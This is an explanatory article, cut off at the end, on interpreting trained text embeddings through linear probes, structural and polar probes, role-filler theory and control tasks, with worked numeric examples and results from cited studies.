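# Explaining text embeddings after training: probes, concept directions and text concepts

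## What a text embedding is and what it means to explain one

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, computes from a piece of text. Texts with related meanings get embeddings that are close together as points in space, so a computer can find documents on a subject by comparing numbers, even when the query and the document share no words. Search engines rely on this, as do programs that sort texts into categories or fetch passages for a chatbot to answer from.

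A text embedding is a long list of numbers, and nobody decided what any of them should stand for. According to OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers for any text by default, and text-embedding-3-large returns 3,072. The ten multilingual models ranked in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model* return between 1,024 and 5,376.

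Text software used to work with counts of words and phrases, parts of speech and grammatical relations, so a person could see what each number measured (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*). The simplest scheme, one-hot encoding, gives each word in the vocabulary its own coordinate. Its vectors are therefore as long as the vocabulary, and they don't show whether two different words are related (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024, *From Word Vectors to Multimodal Embeddings*). Learned embeddings are shorter and capture how words are related, but their coordinates have no labels to show what each one measures.

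The loss matters in practice. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that returns some documents and leaves out another. A user may want to know why, but a high similarity score could reflect a paraphrase, a shared subject or just many shared words. In sensitive fields, the operator may have to justify the result, perhaps in a legal setting.

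### From a text to a vector

Google's EmbeddingGemma is a useful example because *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of every step. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a starting vector. The vectors then pass through 24 layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the others, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". After the last layer, each token's vector has 768 numbers. Pooling then combines these vectors, however many there are, into one. EmbeddingGemma uses mean pooling, which averages them. For n tokens with vectors x₁ to xₙ, the result is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n. One linear map then expands the average to 3,072 numbers, and a second reduces it to the 768 numbers that make up the embedding.

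Gemini Embedding 2, a larger Google model that also accepts images, audio and video, follows the same plan, with a single linear map to 3,072 numbers (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Gemini Embedding 2*). EmbeddingGemma also has a multimodal successor, described in Google's *Read the EmbeddingGemma 2 technical report* (2026).

*Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings* (2025) compares averaging the token vectors with last-token pooling, which keeps only the final token's vector. Last-token pooling suits language models that process text from left to right, because only the final token's vector is computed from the whole text.

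Averaging discards how a text's token vectors scatter around their centre. Two texts with the same centre but different scatter therefore get the same embedding, and no later explanation can recover the difference from the vector. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured this loss with a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar averages and dissimilar scatter. Across all pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts, the average score was 0.396 for the older language model BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, an embedding model built from BERT. GTE-base apparently scores lower because its layers bunch the token vectors of a text tightly together, which leaves little scatter to lose. One of the eight embedding models they tested did worse than the model it came from, but for most modern encoders the average seems to be a fair summary of the token vectors.

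What makes related texts land close together is contrastive training. The developers collect pairs, such as a question q and a passage p⁺ that answers it, and process many pairs at once. Leaving out some refinements, the quantity that training pushes down for each question is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(q, pⱼ)/τ) ]

where sim is a similarity score, the sum runs over all the passages in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The loss falls when the question moves towards its own passage and away from everyone else's. Sport, sentiment and grammar appear nowhere in the formula. If an embedding reflects them, that is because they helped to tell the pairs apart.

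### Embeddings and activations

A network's activations at a given layer are the vectors it computes there before its final output. A chatbot's language model has activations too, but its final output is a prediction of the next token, so it has no embedding in the sense used here unless someone extracts one. *Text2Token* (2025) describes a method that does this by prompting a language model to express a sentence in one word and using the last layer's vector for the last token as the embedding.

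Which methods apply depends on whether the vector is an activation or a final embedding. The model uses an activation in further computation, so adding a vector to it can change what the model writes next. This technique, called steering, applies to activations. An embedding is the model's final output, so editing it changes only what other software does with it, such as which documents a search returns. Comparing a vector with the names of concepts is mostly used for final embeddings, because an encoder has to map the names into the same space. Most of the other methods work on both: classifiers that predict a property from a vector, directions that represent a category, the removal of a property, learned lists of features, and translation into sentences.

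*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports that a few coordinates of an activation can be much larger than the rest, and that the vectors of two random tokens tend to point in similar directions. A high similarity between two activations may therefore mean little.

### Dot product, cosine and projection

Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers, and gave a match report the vector a = (2, 1, 2), an interview with a player b = (1, 2, 2), and a tax form c = (−2, 2, 1). The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results:

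a · b = 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8

a · c = 2×(−2) + 1×2 + 2×1 = 0

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths as well as their directions. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths. The length of a is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and b and c have the same length, so the cosine similarity of a and b is 8/9, about 0.89, and that of a and c is 0. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. OpenAI scales its embeddings to length 1, so their dot product equals their cosine similarity (OpenAI, *Embeddings FAQ*).

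The projection of a vector onto a direction measures how far the vector extends along that direction. It is the dot product of the vector with u, a vector of length 1 that points in that direction. If u = (0.8, 0, 0.6) were a direction for "sports", the match report would score 2.8, the interview 2.0 and the tax form −1.0.

### Why a single coordinate rarely has a meaning

The similarity between two texts doesn't determine what the first number in their embeddings measures, because rotating the space changes that number but not the similarity. For example, a 45-degree rotation in the plane of the first two coordinates moves the match report to (0.71, 2.12, 2) and the interview to (−0.71, 2.12, 2). Their first coordinates had the same sign before the rotation and now have opposite signs, but the dot product is still 8, both lengths are still 3, and the cosine is still 0.89.

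This holds for any rotation in any number of dimensions. A rotation is a matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, the identity matrix, so (Qa)ᵀ(Qb) = aᵀQᵀQb = aᵀb; *Exploiting Distribution Constraints for Scalable and Efficient Image Retrieval* (2024) gives the short proof for cosines. The contrastive loss depends only on similarities, so it is the same for a space and its rotated copy. Rotation changes an embedding's coordinates, but its score on a direction stays the same if the direction is rotated too, so the match report still scores 2.8 on the rotated sports direction.

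According to *Word Embeddings* (2020), each new training run on the same texts leaves the space of word vectors in a random orientation, so comparing a word's coordinates across two runs is meaningless. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a similar result for embeddings that feed a predictor, and concludes that interpretation should use relations within the space rather than coordinate values. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say that such a space has no privileged basis. They contrast it with network layers that apply a non-linear function to each coordinate separately, which can encourage single coordinates to align with features.

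The argument is about what the loss permits, which may differ from what training produces. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on the activations of 12 language models. They matched each coordinate of one model to the best-correlated coordinate of another, checked the match on new sentences, and repeated the exercise after random rotations. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after rotation, a small gap that appeared in every pair of models. When they matched coordinates to linguistic features instead, such as grammatical correctness or how pleasant a word's meaning is, the gap was between 0.018 and 0.054. The best rotation they could find did far better than the original coordinates on every target. A possible cause of the original coordinates' small advantage over random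 rotations is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update of each weight separately; *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) gives the same explanation. So the coordinates of a language model's activations are slightly better than arbitrary, but still a poor place to look for concepts. The experiment did not test whether the same holds for the output of embedding models.

Developers train many embedding models, including both Google models, by applying the loss to the first few hundred coordinates as well as to the full vector, so that users can shorten embeddings. This is called Matryoshka training, after the nested dolls. A rotation that mixes early and late coordinates would undo this, so the order of the coordinates matters in these models. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, found that the early coordinates vary much more from text to text than the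 later ones, which suggests that they hold more information, though it doesn't give any single coordinate a meaning.

The information in an embedding seems to be spread thinly over all its coordinates. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted a random half of the coordinates in six encoders and lost less than 10 percent of performance in search and classification. They also deleted coordinates one at a time. For the encoder E5-large, deleting any one of 430 of the 1,024 coordinates raised the average classification score, but the score stayed between about 0.714 and 0.715 whichever coordinate they deleted.

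### What counts as an explanation

There are two ways to explain what an embedding encodes. One is to build the encoder so that its coordinates have known meanings from the start, for example by making each one the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text. The other is post-hoc explanation, which means working out what the vectors of an already trained encoder represent without changing the encoder.

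Embeddings designed to be interpretable have drawbacks. Opitz and colleagues note that question-based embeddings do not yet seem to perform as well as ordinary ones, probably because it is hard to find questions that suit all texts. They also describe S3BERT, an encoder that reserves blocks of coordinates for aspects such as negation or number. Its embeddings can be used to show that "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" differ in number and agree in most other respects, but the individual coordinates within a block still cannot be interpreted. Anyone who has already indexed millions of documents with an ordinary encoder would also need to embed them all again.

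Much of their survey concerns a related problem, why two texts received a certain similarity score. Besides reshaping the space, one can match the tokens of one text to those of the other, or trace the score back through the network to pairs of input words. Explaining a single vector involves three different questions. The first is whether a named property, such as "about sports", is present in the vector. To answer it, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on many labelled embeddings. The second is where in the space that property lies, and whether there is a direction along which texts become more about sports. Concept directions address this question. The third is which words describe an unfamiliar vector. This is the most ambitious question, since nobody names the property in advance.

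An explanation of an embedding can be easy to read and still be wrong. Readability depends on the explanation and its human reader, while faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation matches what the vector encodes. Token matching, for example, produces a readable grid of highlighted word pairs. But by the last layer each token's vector contains so much information from neighbouring tokens that, as Opitz and colleagues warn, the highlighted words may not be the ones that produced the score. Several studies in the survey also found that similarity models neglect negation, so an encoder could give "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" nearly the same vector. A description of that vector as a claim that the drug is safe would read well but be right only about half the time, by luck.

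According to the survey, no current method is guaranteed to be faithful, and it recommends treating each as a separate piece of evidence. That seems right, though methods that share a weakness can agree and still be wrong.

### What access each method needs

People often call neural networks black boxes, in two different senses. In the strict sense, which Saha and colleagues use, a method treats a model as a black box when it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Customers of OpenAI's embedding service are limited to this kind of access, since they send a text and get back a vector. In the looser sense, a model is a black box if it is opaque even to people who can see inside it. Google has released EmbeddingGemma's weights, so anyone can inspect every number at every layer, but inspecting the numbers isn't enough to understand what they mean.

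| Method | Works on | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | embeddings, activations | vectors for many texts and a label for each |
| Concept direction | embeddings, activations | vectors for texts with and without the concept |
| Erasure (removing a concept) | embeddings, activations | labelled vectors; to see the effect on the model itself, a way to put the edited vectors back |
| Steering | activations | control over the model while it runs |
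| Similarity to named concepts | embeddings | the encoder, or a partner trained to share its space, to embed the names |
| Sparse autoencoder (a learned list of features) | embeddings, activations | a very large set of vectors, without labels |
| Translation into sentences | embeddings, activations | usually many texts paired with their vectors, to train the translator |

Where the table lists activations, the researcher also needs access to the model's inner layers. For final embeddings, a paid service is usually enough, so an outsider can probe a commercial encoder without its maker's help. A researcher who has only a file of stored vectors, with no texts, no labels and no name for the encoder, could use only the sparse autoencoder, and nobody could name the features it found.

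## Training a linear classifier to read a property from an embedding

To find out with a probe whether an encoder's embeddings reflect that a text is about sports, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect a few thousand texts and label each one 1 if it is about sports and 0 if it isn't.
2. Run every text through the encoder, leaving the encoder's weights as they are, and save the vectors.
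3. Set aside some of the texts, perhaps a fifth, for testing.
4. Fit a classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts the label from the vector.
5. Measure how often it is right on the texts set aside.
6. Compare that score with guessing, and with what the same classifier achieves on simpler inputs such as word counts.

Step 2 keeps the encoder frozen so that the score describes the original embeddings. If the encoder's weights changed along with the classifier's, the encoder would learn about sports from the labels.

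Logistic regression takes the dot product of the vector h with a vector of weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Fitting means choosing w and b to make this quantity as small as possible over N training texts with labels yᵢ:

loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α‖w‖²

The first part is large when the classifier gives a low probability to the correct label. The second part, regularization, penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

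Suppose the embeddings are (2, 1, 2) for the match report, (1, 2, 2) for the interview with a player and (−2, 2, 1) for the tax form, with w = (1.5, −0.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The match report's score is 1.5×2 − 0.5×1 + 0.5×2 − 1 = 2.5, which gives a probability of 0.92 that it is about sports. The interview scores 0.5, which gives 0.62, and the tax form scores −4.5, which gives 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, all three are classified correctly, and the first part of the loss is 0.188.

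Doubling w and b would change none of these decisions, but it would make the classifier more confident and cut the first part of the loss to 0.107. If a flat boundary separates the training texts perfectly, the weights could keep growing this way without limit, but the penalty prevents it. With α = 0.01, the total loss is 0.2155 for the original weights and 0.2167 for the doubled ones, so doubling them no longer helps. Researchers usually try several values of α and keep the one that works best on a separate validation set.

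For more than two classes, the classifier computes one score per class and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is convex whether there are two classes or more, as Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Training therefore can't get stuck in a worse local minimum, so poor performance reflects the embeddings rather than an unlucky run.

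### A probe at every layer

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of probing to a series of studies that began in 2015, most of them about language. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear probe at every layer of a network. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once without affecting it.

Their networks classified images. On ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into ImageNet categories, a linear probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 percent of the time. The error was 94 percent after the first of the network's 16 blocks and 31 percent after the last, and it fell at every block but one.

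A layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it can't add any information about the image, but it can put the information in a form that is easier to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but people can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph. A linear probe therefore measures how easy a property is to read from a vector, which is a narrower question than whether the vector contains it.

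They also found that a network doesn't need training to make a property easier to read. In an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8 to 2 percent across the layers. An untrained copy of the encoder is therefore a useful baseline.

### Ten properties of a sentence

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known set of probing tasks for whole-sentence embeddings. The encoders in the study are long out of date, but its tasks and baselines still show what a careful probing study involves.

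They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from books and built ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 for testing. Two tasks test surface properties, namely the sentence's length and which of 1,000 words it contains. Three concern syntax: whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, how deep the sentence's grammatical tree is, and which sequence of phrases makes up the tree's top level. The other five, which they call semantic, cover the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, whether its object is singular or plural, whether a random noun or verb has replaced an original word, and whether two joined clauses have been swapped.

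Much of the work went into preventing probes from using shortcuts. In the tense task, no verb form from the training sentences appears as the main verb of a test sentence, so a probe can't succeed by memorizing verbs. Long sentences tend to have deep syntax trees, so the sampling removed the correlation between length and depth. Where a word was replaced, the substitute formed about equally common pairs with the neighbouring words as the original word did.

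Conneau and colleagues used three types of encoder. Two were recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word in both directions. One kept the final state as the embedding, and the other kept the highest value that each coordinate reached. The third was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words in small windows. Each type had one untrained version and seven versions trained on different tasks: translating English into French, German or Finnish, reproducing the input, writing out its parse tree, predicting the next sentence, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

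The table gives test accuracy in percent for the recurrent encoder that keeps the highest values, trained on English–French translation. The last column shows results for a small neural network with one hidden layer, used instead of logistic regression.

| Task | Guessing | Average of word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder | Trained encoder, hidden-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
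| Length | 20.0 | 54.8 | 66.2 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | – |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.3 | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 45.7 | 51.7 |
| Top-level phrases | 5.0 | 63.1 | 68.8 | 80.5 | 81.9 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 87.8 | 89.5 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Object number | 50.0 | 79.3 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
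| Replaced word | 50.0 | 50.3 | 73.0 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| Swapped clauses | 50.0 | 52.7 | 69.1 | 71.8 | 75.4 |

A classifier predicts the main verb's tense from the encoder's embeddings with 87.8 percent accuracy, but this doesn't show that the encoder identifies the main verb. A plain average of word vectors, which ignores word order, does just as well, because the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence in 95.2 percent of the test sentences. The labels came from an automatic parser, and a check of 200 sentences found only 85 percent of its tense labels correct, so some of the measured accuracy probably comes from matching the parser's mistakes.

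More surprisingly, a probe on the untrained encoder detects replaced words 73 percent of the time, slightly more often than a linear probe on the trained encoder. There is no obvious explanation, since averaged word vectors do no better than guessing. The results for the untrained encoder don't resemble human judgments either. People accepted 62 percent of the sentences as intact, while the probe flagged 83 percent as altered.

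Training on translation made length and top-level phrases easier to recover, more than it helped with other properties, but it made individual words harder to recover. Across more than 40 sets of embeddings, word content was the probing score that correlated with good performance on every practical task tested, such as sentiment classification. Embeddings trained on translation did better on the probing tasks than embeddings trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but worse on the practical tasks. A probe can therefore read a property that contributes little to what people use the embedding for.

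### Probing for grammatical structure

A single label can't capture a sentence's grammar, which linguists often draw as a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The word "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away.

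Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a network's activations reflect such distances. They worked with one vector per word, taken from a single layer, and looked for a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

for every pair of words in every sentence. Training adjusts B to minimize the average absolute difference between the two sides. B plays the part that w plays in logistic regression: it is a linear map, and the network itself stays frozen.

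The distance is squared because this worked better in practice, and geometry suggests why. Suppose every link in a tree is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. By Pythagoras, two words four links apart are then √4 = 2 apart in space, so their squared distance is exactly 4, the number of links between them. Unsquared distances can't exactly match the number of links in a branching tree.

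Connecting all the words with the smallest possible total distance turns the predicted distances back into a tree. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) names Prim's algorithm, a standard method for this. On newspaper sentences, 82.5 percent of the links were correct in trees from layer 15 of the language model BERT-large. Linking each word to the next gets 48.9 percent right, and the best baseline, a recurrent layer with random weights on top of context-free word vectors, reached 59.8 percent. A second matrix, fitted so that ‖Bhᵢ‖² matches a word's depth in the tree, identified the word at the top in about 90 percent of sentences.

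The activations have 1,024 coordinates, but giving B more than 64 or 128 rows brought no further gain, so the tree seems to occupy a small part of the space. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies the same method to current language models, using 64 rows for B.

*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the structural probe with an ordinary parser that had the same number of parameters. The parser was better at extracting trees, placing 11.1 percentage points more links correctly in English, but the probe ranked the distances between words better. Ranking distances is closer to what Hewitt and Manning set out to test, a claim about the geometry of the whole space.

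Distance alone can't separate "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because the links are in the same places. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added direction. For two linked words, their polar probe looks at the difference vector s = hᵢ − hⱼ. Its loss is the structural probe's loss plus a multiple of

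the average of ( cos(Bs, Bs′) − t )²

over pairs of links s and s′, where t is 1 if the links are of the same type, such as verb to subject, and 0 if they are not. This pushes links of one type to point the same way and links of different types to be at right angles. To classify a new link, one finds the type whose average direction it lies along most closely. Whether it points with or against that average shows which word depends on the other.

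The AUC measures how well the directions separate link types. Here it is the chance that two links of the same type have a higher cosine similarity than two links of different types, so guessing would score 50 percent. The polar probe reached 95 percent, the raw activations 80 and the structural probe 74. A polar probe fitted to a language model with random weights stayed at 50 percent, so the probe was not creating the pattern by itself. A stricter score counts a link as correct only if its place, direction and type are all right. On that score, BERT-large got 70.2 percent, Llama-2-7B 62.9 and Mistral-7B 60.6.

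*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier work from grammar to meaning. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of family trees, metro maps, objects on a grid, people who follow or help each other, and variables ordered by size. Each description states relations such as "the ball is left of the plane" in random order. Related things tend to appear close together in the text, so a probe might pick up that closeness instead of the relations themselves. To avoid this, the researchers listed all the names again at the end, in a fixed order, and read the activations there.

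The probe multiplies the difference between two embeddings, hᵢ − hⱼ, by a matrix B. The length of the resulting vector should increase with the number of relations separating the pair. Its cosine similarity with a learned vector for each relation should indicate which relation holds. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.80 for distance and 0.50 to 0.70 for the type of relation. Both correlations were close to zero when the model's weights were random.

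These correlations come from small worlds, and they weaken as the worlds grow. Adding two people or stations cut the score for relation types by more than half in the social and metro descriptions. Rewording the relations hurt the results little, but renaming the people and objects hurt them considerably more, which suggests that the probe had partly learned the names in its training set. Also, no model can fit family trees or metro maps exactly into a flat space. The method seems to find a real regularity, but so far only in tidy cases.

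### Reading grammaticality from language models

The probability a language model gives a sentence often doesn't match whether the sentence is grammatical. People quite often write the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are on the table", whereas a grammatical sentence about something strange may never occur. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to test whether activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability does.

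They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring words and punctuation marks. As a check, they had Claude Opus 4.6 judge a sample, and it rated about 94 percent of the damaged sentences unacceptable. They then fitted the regularized logistic regression described above to the activation at the last token of each sentence, after rescaling every coordinate to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The six models, from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, had between 1 and 9 billion parameters. For each model, they kept the layer where the classifier did best on validation sentences, usually one near the middle.

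The main test used sentences that linguists had written or collected. The errors in them, such as the one in "The cats licked itself", were much subtler than random damage. On BLiMP, a large English collection, the AUC (here the chance that a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one) was 0.71 to 0.79 for the probe and 0.58 to 0.62 for probability per token. Probability did much better when the two sentences differed only in the error, choosing the right one 75 to 80 percent of the time, but the probe was still more accurate, at 80 to 88 percent.

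The probe was trained only on English, but it mostly outperformed probability in six other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, for example, its AUC on Swedish was 0.83, compared with 0.66 for probability.

However, the probe did worse than probability at choosing between paired sentences involving ellipsis, where a speaker leaves words out, and between paired sentences in Dutch. It also did worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as an actor winning an award and an actor winning a battle. This last result supports the researchers' interpretation, since a probe for grammar ought to ignore plausibility. The probe's scores correlated only moderately with the probabilities, at 0.09 to 0.47, so the probe doesn't simply reproduce probability.

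With an AUC below 0.8, the probe is far from reliable at judging grammar. But training it on text with crude, random damage also helps it detect errors of a different kind, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorized what random damage looks like.

### Why a linear probe can work

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) offers an explanation, based on roles and fillers, of why a weighted sum should be enough to read who did what in a sentence. In "the actor will see the chef", the roles are subject, verb and object, and the fillers are "actor", "see" and "chef". In this account, each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. The product f rᵀ is a matrix that binds a filler to its role, and the sum of these matrices represents the sentence.

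Suppose that, ignoring the verb, the subject is "actor", with vector (2, 1), and the object is "chef", with vector (0, 3). The subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). Adding the outer products of each noun with its role gives a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 0) gives (2, 1), the vector for "actor", and multiplying it by (0, 1) gives (0, 3), the vector for "chef". Swapping the two nouns changes the matrix, but would not change the plain sum of their vectors. The nouns can be recovered whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, because for each role j there is then a vector uⱼ whose dot product with that role is 1 and with every other role is 0.

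Zhang and McCoy hypothesize that a real sentence vector is approximately such a matrix, written out as a list of numbers and passed through one linear map W with a constant b added. They fitted the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to sentences of the form "the [subject] will [verb] the [object]", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The reconstruction accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in the vectors for three embedding models, including EmbeddingGemma. It accounted for more than 60 percent for three language models, where they used the activations at the full stop.

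If the hypothesis holds, one can write down a probe instead of training it. It has to undo W, multiply by uⱼ to extract the filler, and compare the result with the vector of every known filler. Each step is linear, so together they make a single linear probe with weights

W_probe = F (uⱼᵀ ⊗ I) W⁺ and constant −W_probe b

where F holds the filler vectors, W⁺ is the approximate inverse of W, and ⊗ I applies uⱼ to every coordinate of the filler. Probes built this way largely matched the accuracy of trained ones. The probes for subject and object also share the same filler vectors and differ only in uⱼ, so an actor apparently gets much the same code in either role.

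The construction still depends on labels, because Zhang and McCoy gave the fitting procedure the word that filled each role. All the sentences also followed a single template. The result is good evidence that role-and-filler structure would make linear probes succeed, but weaker evidence that encoders use that structure for ordinary prose.

### Linear or deeper probes

A probe with several layers will usually score higher than a linear one. The main objection to deeper probes is that they can compute the property themselves rather than read it from the embedding. In the extreme case, a large enough network could learn to parse from the words alone, and its success would reveal nothing about how the encoder arranges its vectors. Hewitt and Manning conceded that a deep probe would almost certainly have recovered better trees than theirs, but they chose a linear map because it tests a strict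 and specific claim. Diego-Simón and colleagues restricted their 2024 probe to linear maps for a similar reason, since they define a representation as information that a linear map can read.

A linear probe can miss information that a vector contains. Suppose an encoder placed questions at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and statements at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The product of the two coordinates separates them perfectly, since it is 1 for questions and −1 for statements. But no straight line separates them, and logistic regression fitted to equal numbers of texts at each point would set both weights to zero and give every text a probability of 0.5.

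Probes may also miss information that real encoders store. When Conneau and colleagues trained their recurrent encoder to reproduce its input, the probe could identify the word in a sentence only 17.5 percent of the time, compared with 88.8 percent before training. An encoder that has learned to reproduce sentences presumably keeps their words, and the researchers suspect that it stores them in a form their probes couldn't easily read. Zhang and McCoy found a clearer case in small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. The networks did this perfectly, so their vectors must have contained every symbol, but in two of the three network types, linear probes could not reliably recover the symbols at some positions.

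Adding a hidden layer to the probe helps more for some properties than others. In the table above, it added 1.4 points for top-level phrases but 6 for tree depth, and only tree depth, replaced words and swapped clauses gained more than 3. These three tasks arguably need the most detailed knowledge of language. The gain is ambiguous, though, because the hidden layer might be reading information that the embedding encodes in a more complicated way, or computing more of the property itself. Researchers try to separate the two by training the same probe on random labels and measuring how well it learns them.

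## Why a high probe score can mislead, and the controls for it

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes training a probe on random labels, a control task that measures how much the probe can learn by itself.

### Random labels

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. The probe reads the vector of one word in a sentence and chooses one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. To build the control task, Hewitt and Liang

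1. listed every distinct word in the corpus,
2. drew a random tag for each word, with common tags coming up more often, as they do in real text,
3. gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence, and
4. trained a new probe on these tags and tested it on other sentences.

Suppose the draw makes "the" a past-tense verb, "dog" a preposition and "ran" an adjective. Then "dog" is a preposition in "the dog ran" and also in "troubles dog him", where it is really a verb. No rule of grammar predicts these tags. The probe can only recognize the word from its vector and remember which tag goes with it, and it has to guess for words it never met in training. The measure of interest is

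selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

The table gives their results in percent for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

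A large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 21 on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps the probe memorize. Even the linear probe memorizes a lot, since 1,024 coordinates and 45 tags give it about 46,000 weights. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, switches off random units during training. It didn't help here, and the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better.

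Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe is right 97.2 percent of the time on ELMo's first layer, 96.6 percent on its second and 96.3 percent on an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors. The second layer is barely more accurate than the untrained one, but it has the highest selectivity of the three, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from recognizing individual words, which is harder to do from the second.

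### What a score on random labels measures

Control tasks rest on the assumption that the vectors can't contain random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that this is only partly true. They trained 200 vectors to go in front of the text and lead a frozen GPT-2 model to output the tag itself, without an added classifier. This method reached 74.48 percent on random tags, compared with 48.75 percent for a linear probe. Its selectivity was 19.8 points, half that of the linear probe, so by that measure it would be the worst of the three methods they compared.

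They then repeated the test on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Prompting's accuracy on the random tags fell to 7.66 percent, barely above the 6.58 percent from always choosing the most common tag. The other probes fell too, but less. On the real tags, prompting scored 13 percent with the untrained model, while the linear probe scored 39 percent. By this baseline, prompting learns the least by itself, so the two standard controls lead to opposite conclusions about prompting.

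A score on random labels therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe. Presumably, training makes it easier to tell which word an activation belongs to, which is all a control task requires. Low selectivity may mean that the probe is too powerful, or just that words are easy to identify from the vectors.

Control tasks also need items that appear in both the training and the test set. A word appears in many sentences, but a whole text normally appears once. If a researcher gave each of 5,000 texts a random sports label, a probe could not learn the test labels from the training texts, and every probe would score about 50 percent. Selectivity would then be the ordinary accuracy minus about 50 points. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) had this problem with tasks in which no sequence of words appeared in both sets. It scored these tasks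 with R², the share of the variation in a quantity that a probe predicts. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average and negative for anything worse. The control probes had a negative R², so selectivity was higher than the score on the real task.

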